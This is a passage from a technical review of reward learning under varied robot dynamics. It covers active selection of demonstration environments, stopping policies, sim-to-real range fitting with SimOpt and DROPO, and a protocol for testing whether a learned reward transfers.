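A small experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues comes closest to a range test for learned rewards. They generated random worlds with 50 states and 4 actions, then altered the transition probabilities to create new environments. For the expert's environments, they limited the total change in the next-state probabilities after any action to 0.5, so at most a quarter of the probability could move from some next states to others. The learner saw one demonstration in each of ten rounds and inferred a reward with a Bayesian method. The researchers then trained new policies on that reward in 500 test environments and repeated this with increasingly large changes to the dynamics.

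The loss grew with the size of the changes, whether the expert had demonstrated only in the base world, in randomly chosen environments or in actively chosen ones. Active choice gave the lowest loss. A perfectly correct reward would have had no loss at any level, so the growth must come from errors in the reward that larger changes expose. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention no sudden failure once the test variation passes 0.5. This fits the two-exit example, where the error grows steadily with distance and does not jump at the edge of the range.

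Learning from several environments can also help when the target is the same as the base world. When the test environment did not vary, the reward learned from demonstrations in actively chosen environments was slightly better than the one learned from demonstrations in the base world. The extra environments seem to have made each demonstration more informative.

The robot experiments with DR-AIRL also test rewards, but they give less evidence about what happens outside the range. The test environments had the same kinds of changes to gravity and the robots' bodies as the demonstration environments, and DR-AIRL scored about as well in both. Its scores should have dropped if the test environments had been far outside the range.

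Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's windy grid comes closer to a reversed effect, because one expert faced a north wind and one target had a south wind, but the grid was tiny and the method used no discriminator.

None of these experiments tests a reward that a discriminator learned across several dynamics by retraining a policy on it with gravity, mass or friction clearly outside the training range.

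### Demonstrations from a range that is too wide

Widening the range makes it more likely to contain the target, but some of the added environments may be useless for demonstrations. Kleine Buening and colleagues randomized a grid maze by placing an obstacle on each tile with probability 0.3. The obstacles can cut the expert off from every goal, and its demonstrations then carry no information about the reward. The learner saw three mazes with two demonstrations in each, so a single unsolvable maze wasted a third of its data.

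Other environments are solvable but uninformative. In the two-exit example, if x is uniformly random between −1 and 1, a fifth of the demonstrations come from values between −0.2 and 0.2. The two actions have nearly the same effect there, so these demonstrations supply only about 1% of the information about v, the difference in value between the exits. They still help to estimate d, the difference in reward between the actions.

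A wide range also makes it harder for the expert to know which dynamics it faces. An expert that can't tell x = 1 from x = −1 has no reason to prefer either action, so it chooses each half the time in both environments. The learner then solves d + v = 0 and d − v = 0 and infers that the expert has no preference between the exits. Human experts may face a milder version of this problem. Someone who doesn't know how slippery a floor is will probably walk slowly, and the learner may mistake this caution for a preference for walking slowly.

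### Over-cautious policies

The evidence that wide ranges harm policies is stronger, though it comes from work where the reward was already known. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favor actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave conservatively even on the standard robot. Implausible combinations of parameters can also teach the policy to ignore differences that matter. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly found that more randomization made policies more robust but limited their performance.

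A range can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in following the commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Sideways speed and turning were about the same with all three.

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested whether it is enough for the randomized range to contain the target dynamics. They trained policies to control a simulated pendulum with a true mass of 2.0 and a true length of 1.5. The learner's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

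| Training range | Contains the true values? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50% of the initial guess | No | −764 |
| 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | Yes | −749 |
| Single estimate from 50 trial runs on the target | No, but closer than the initial guess | −337 |

The wide range did no better than the first one, even though it contained the target. The single estimate did far better, although its combined error in mass and length still averaged 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation for the wide range's result is that one policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples near that value.

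Other factors may explain part of the wide range's poor result. Rizvi and Tomar note that the policy has little control over the pendulum at extreme values and that 75,000 training steps may be too few for such a varied task. Randomization did help when the true values were further from the initial guess and the learner had no measurements. The simulator could reproduce the target exactly given the right mass and length. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves out effects such as backlash or delays, but they didn't test this.

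Theory also suggests that a wider range can hurt performance. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) discusses a bound on how far a policy trained with uniform randomization falls short of the best possible policy in the real system. When the candidate simulators differ clearly from one another, the bound grows roughly with the cube of their number, so doubling the number of candidates multiplies it by about eight. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may grow more slowly. The bound also assumes that one of the candidates matches the real system, so it doesn't apply when the range misses the target dynamics.

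Fickinger and colleagues study fitting the range to recordings from the target instead. They prove that with enough data the fitted range shrinks to the true parameters, if the simulator can represent the target and the data can distinguish the true parameters from others.

These findings favor using demonstrations from very different dynamics to identify the reward, then training a policy on that reward with a narrow range near the target. Learning a reward first lets the designer choose the two ranges separately, whereas a method that learns only a policy, such as RIME, has to use one range for both purposes.

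### Stopping when the dynamics look unfamiliar

A policy that may not cope with the target dynamics could detect this and stop. *Learning When to Stop*, by Surbhi Goel, Jonathan Pei and James Wang, develops a method called SeqRejectron to do this. It uses ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and state-only recordings of the same expert in the target environment. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the method has four steps.

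1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrations.
2. Choose one of them to run.
3. Use the recordings from the target to select a small set of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

The validators stand in for the expert, whose policy is unknown but is one of the candidates. The aim is for a validator to disagree with the chosen policy no later than the expert would. A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If the learner draws 19 validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the extra policy disagrees before all the validators at most 5% of the time. Goel, Pei and Wang use game theory to extend this to any candidate, including the expert.

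Goel, Pei and Wang prove that the policy will rarely stop in the training environment and that, before it stops in the target, it will do almost as well as the expert. Both errors fall roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them takes about four times as many recordings. Experts who act partly at random require more data. The paper also analyzes a version that hands control to the expert instead of stopping, as a self-driving car might hand over to a human driver.

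These guarantees allow the policy to stop immediately in the target every time, which would be safe but useless. Unless the two environments are similar enough, the guarantees don't limit how often it stops there. The method also needs recordings from the target, so it can't prepare a robot for dynamics nobody has seen.

Stopping works best when the target leads to unfamiliar states, and it can miss a reversed effect. In the two-exit example, suppose an expert at x = 1 always chooses action a. Every policy that agrees with the demonstrations also chooses a at the start. The start state looks the same at x = −1, so no validator triggers a stop, and the policy takes the worthless exit. The main guarantee still holds because it compares the policy with an expert who keeps choosing a. If the expert switches to b, the correct action there, only a weaker guarantee applies, and it weakens further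 as the expert's behavior differs more between the two environments.

A similar check on rewards could catch this case. An engineer could take several rewards that fit the demonstrations, train a new policy on each in a simulator of the target, and hold off deploying the robot if the policies disagreed. In the two-exit example, the true reward and its shaped version fit the softmax expert equally well at x = 1 but lead to opposite actions at x = −1.

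## How should the training dynamics be chosen and the reward tested?

When several rewards fit the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour under some other dynamics, those dynamics are a good choice for the expert's next demonstration. Finding them takes extra computation, but that is usually much easier to obtain than the expert's time. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

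### Demonstrating where the current reward would lose most

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment where they expect the current reward estimate to do worst. For each available environment T, they calculate

expected loss(T) = average over R of [V*(R,T) − V(R,T,π)].

Here R is a candidate reward that fits the demonstrations so far, and π is the optimal policy in T for the current reward estimate. V*(R,T) is the most any policy could earn in T if R were the true reward, and V(R,T,π) is what π would earn. The expert gives the next demonstration in the environment with the largest expected loss.

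In the Bayesian version of the method, the candidates are random samples of plausible rewards and the current estimate is their average. If the expected loss is zero in every available environment and the true reward is among the candidates, then a policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the true reward in each of those environments, and the learner can stop asking.

Suppose the learner in the two-exit example has demonstrations from x = 1 and considers three rewards equally likely: the true one (d = 0, v = 1.8), the fully shaped one (d = 1.8, v = 0) and the one halfway between. Their average is d = 0.9 and v = 0.9, so an agent that maximizes it chooses action a at every x above −1. At x = 0.9, a is the best action under all three rewards, so the expected loss is zero. At x = −0.5, choosing a would lose 0.9 under the first reward and nothing under the other two,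 so the expected loss is 0.3. At x = −1, the expected loss is 0.6 whichever action the agent takes. The expert should therefore demonstrate at x = −1, where demonstrations would also best distinguish the three rewards.

The clearest example of the method is the grid maze with three goals, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles between rounds, and it saw two expert demonstrations in each maze. Each new layout made the expert walk to a goal that the reward estimate didn't yet include. After three rounds, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. Six demonstrations in the original maze did not reveal all the goals, and neither did six spread across three random mazes. In a second maze, the chosen layouts again revealed all three goals, while each alternative revealed only one.

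Mazes suit this method unusually well because a single obstacle can block the nearest goal. Changing gravity or friction alters the whole task and gives the learner much less control over what the expert reveals. This may be why ED-AIRL, the adversarial version, clearly beat random selection in the continuous maze but not on the hopper or half-cheetah.

AIRL produces a single reward rather than a set of plausible ones, so ED-AIRL has to construct the candidates separately. It learns one reward from each environment's demonstrations, treats these rewards as equally likely, and uses AIRL-ME's shared reward as the current estimate. In five runs on the continuous maze, it consistently avoided layouts that resembled the original and uninformative layouts, including the one where the agent can't move. But the candidates represent uncertainty poorly. They may disagree only because AIRL training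 is unstable, and if they all contain the same mistake, the expected loss will not reflect it.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. Before round k, ED-AIRL trains k policies in every candidate environment, one on the shared reward and one on each of the k − 1 separate rewards. With five candidates each time, it trains 70 policies over five rounds and 270 over ten. Five rounds on a simulated robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

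### Demonstrating where there is most left to learn

Villin and colleagues choose dynamics by how much information a demonstration would add. Let u be a direction in which the reward could change, such as raising d and lowering v by the same amount. Demonstrations under dynamics P are informative about u if the expert's choices there would change noticeably when the reward changed in that direction. The information gain of P is

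gain(P) = max over u of [information about u from P] / [information about u collected so far].

In the two-exit example, demonstrations at x = 1 leave the direction that raises d and lowers v almost undetermined. A demonstration at x = 0.9 provides about 0.0014 units of information about that direction, while one at x = −1 provides about 0.49, or 350 times as much.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the reward estimate is reasonably accurate, the loss of a policy retrained under P is at most about gain(P) times an error term that is the same for all P. The dynamics with the largest gain are therefore the most informative ones for demonstrations, and also the ones where a policy retrained on the current reward might do worst.

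The exact gain depends on the true reward, so the method has to estimate it. During a warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn. The learner then uses its current reward to estimate the gain in each environment. The expert demonstrates where the estimate is largest, and the learner updates its reward.

After the warm-up, the guaranteed worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks at a rate that depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. A demonstration in one environment also lowers the gain of every other environment that would reveal the same parts of the reward. If 99 of 100 environments are near-copies of each other, a few demonstrations in one of them lower the gain of all 99, and the learner moves on to the remaining one. Cycling through the list would give that environment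 only 1% of the demonstrations.

The guarantee assumes a reward built from known features, a softmax expert whose degree of randomness the learner knows, and a finite list of dynamics that the learner can simulate. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, an imperfect expert adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. The number of environments still affects the warm-up, which can take at most half the rounds.

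That last condition is very demanding. With the episode length and expert randomness that Villin and colleagues used, the proof's formula for ending the warm-up would require at least millions of rounds. They ran 100 rounds and set the warm-up length by hand, so their results are evidence about the selection rule but don't confirm the theorem.

For dynamics not on the list, the guarantee has a second term, which covers parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. Neither more demonstrations nor better selection reduces this term. In the two-exit example, the list would have to include a slippery floor to show whether the reward at exit B is for entering or for staying.

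In a set of 100 small mazes, selecting mazes by information gain from the start reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. With a warm-up that took a third of the budget, selection by information gain needed about 60 demonstrations. In random worlds where some environments were near-duplicates, the warm-up raised the final loss by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. On unseen worlds, selection by information gain had a worst loss of 0.126, compared with 0.165 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule. Selection had little effect when the training worlds were about equally different from one another.

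The two rules treat impossible tasks differently. In a maze where the expert can't reach any goal, no policy does better than another, so the expected loss is close to zero and Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule does not select the maze. Villin and colleagues' rule often selected such mazes. A softmax expert that can move around but reach no goal wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. That inference is sound for the simulated expert, but a human operator asked to demonstrate an impossible task would probably just stop.

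If the expert is available for only one session, the learner must choose all the environments beforehand. Villin and colleagues tested a version that chooses them by calculating the gains as if the reward were zero. It performed nearly as well as step-by-step selection in the random worlds but worse than simple cycling in the mazes.

Their method needs much less computation for selection than ED-AIRL because it reuses policies it has already trained to estimate the reward. To extend it beyond small worlds, they suggest using a neural network for the reward and treating only its last layer as uncertain.

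### Fitting a range to the target

The demonstrations should still come from varied dynamics, but recordings from the target can help set the narrow range of dynamics for later training a policy on the learned reward.

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which alternates between a simulator and a real robot.

1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution of physical parameters.
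2. Run the policy a few times on the real robot.
3. Run it in simulators with many different parameter values and measure how far each simulated run is from the real ones.
4. Move the distribution a limited distance towards the values that gave the closest match, and return to the first step.

In one SimOpt task, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Each round used three real runs, and each update of the distribution of simulator parameters used 9,600 simulated samples. After two rounds of updates, the robot succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. SimOpt needs a reward to train the policy in the simulator, but it doesn't need one on the real robot.

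*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2023) fits simulator parameters to existing recordings and needs no reward. It sets the simulator to a recorded state, repeats the recorded action under many parameter values, and measures the spread of next states. It then adjusts the mean and variance of each parameter to make the recorded next state as likely as possible. From eight seconds of noiseless data, it recovered the masses of a simulated hopper almost exactly. Thirteen seconds of a person guiding a real arm by hand were enough to fit a range. A policy trained in that range pushed an unevenly loaded box to within about 2 centimetres of its target in the best cases.

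The recording has to contain motion that depends on the parameters being fitted. Friction, for example, can't be estimated from an object that never moves. The designer must still decide which parameters to fit. To test the effect of an error in a parameter left out of the fit, Tiboni and colleagues set the hopper's torso mass 1 kilogram too low and kept it there. DROPO compensated by changing the other masses and widening their ranges, and the resulting policies did almost as well as those trained in the correct simulator.

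Fickinger and colleagues proved that a fitted range shrinks to the true parameters under the right conditions, so a range that stays wide suggests the simulator is missing something. It can also mean the recording is noisier than the designer assumed.

The most direct way to choose a range requires the true reward in the target, which is unknown here. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained a policy on each candidate distribution and adjusted the distribution to raise the policy's return in the target. In transfers between two simulators, this beat an untuned default by 102% on average for the hopper and 80% for the walker. Using a learned reward instead would be circular, because if it mistakenly rewarded hard shoves, the search would select whichever range produced the hardest shoves.

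SimOpt could use a learned reward more safely, because it compares movements rather than returns. But if the reward were wrong, the real robot would carry out the wrong behaviour during the fitting. DROPO avoids this because the designer can fit the range before learning any reward. It could estimate the source dynamics from the expert's demonstrations, if they include actions. An expert who always moves smoothly may not reveal every parameter, though, so adding a few deliberately varied movements would help.

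### A test for transfer

Testing a learned reward requires knowing the true reward, so a designer should try the method on a task with a known reward before relying on it elsewhere. The designer should set the test dynamics aside before training begins. If the learner selects its own training dynamics, the ones it evaluated and rejected don't count as unseen, because they influenced the selection.

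Some test values should lie between the training values and others at increasing distances outside their range. At least one test should change a parameter that stayed fixed in training. The worst scores are also worth reporting, since averages can hide failures. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' test mazes, where the expert scores 100, AIRL averaged 52 but had a lower quartile of 30, while ED-AIRL's lower quartile was 52.

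The main measurement is the re-optimization test, which trains a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. Each reward needs more than one new policy. McKinney and colleagues repeated reward learning ten times for each setting on the half-cheetah and trained five new policies on every reward. In a small two-room world, some new policies did much better than the policy trained alongside the reward, while almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures. If policies trained on the same reward perform very differently, the reward is unreliable for training from scratch. Reward learning itself is unstable if those policies perform similarly but results vary from one learned reward to the next.

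The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on rewards corrected using feedback. Longer training improved the policy in a pandemic simulation, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when training ran for many more steps than reward learning had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for both, but a heavier robot may take longer to learn. An experimenter should therefore record the true score throughout training and fix the stopping point in advance. Choosing the best stopping point afterwards would require the true score, which is unavailable when the true reward is unknown.

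Researchers should compare the new policies with several baselines, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and total number of demonstrations for all of them. If the method chooses its own environments, one baseline should choose them at random, to show how much the selection helps beyond the variety of environments.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A policy trained on the true reward also does badly in the target | The target is too hard or the training too short, and the learned reward may be fine |
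| New policies do badly even under the source dynamics | The reward can't train a policy from scratch, whatever the physics |
| The original policy does just as well without retraining | The learned reward adds nothing on this task |
| A state-only reward from one environment does just as well | Varying the dynamics adds nothing on this task |
| Scores are good inside the training range and fall steadily outside it | The reward contains small errors that grow with distance |
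| Scores collapse only when a previously fixed parameter changes | The demonstrations left that part of the reward undetermined |

These scores can show that a reward fails, but not whether the discriminator learned to recognize the physics. To help check this, the experimenter can freeze the discriminator, record its internal features on many steps, and train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict friction or mass from them. The probe's test should use entire episodes excluded from its training. Friction stays constant within an episode, so a probe tested on other steps from its training episodes could identify the episode and output the friction it memorized.

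In AIRL-ME, the probe should be applied to the shared reward g, because the shaping terms are supposed to depend on the physics. ADAIL needs a new probe even though its discriminator has a second head. Training optimized the features against that particular head, so another network may still be able to predict the friction from them.

A probe can succeed even when the reward is sound, because useful features such as running speed also help to predict friction. To check whether the physics affects the reward improperly, the experimenter can train a good policy on the true reward under each setting and score its behaviour with the learned reward. If the true reward stays the same across settings but the learned reward is lower when the dynamics differ from the source, the discriminator is probably penalizing unfamiliar physics. Chebotar and colleagues suggest deliberately training a classifier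 to do something similar, to measure how far simulated observations are from real ones.

If the probe can't predict the physics and the reward still transfers badly, physics recognition is a less likely cause. Training may instead have erased information that the reward needed. A second probe, trained to predict something the task depends on, such as running speed, would help test that explanation.
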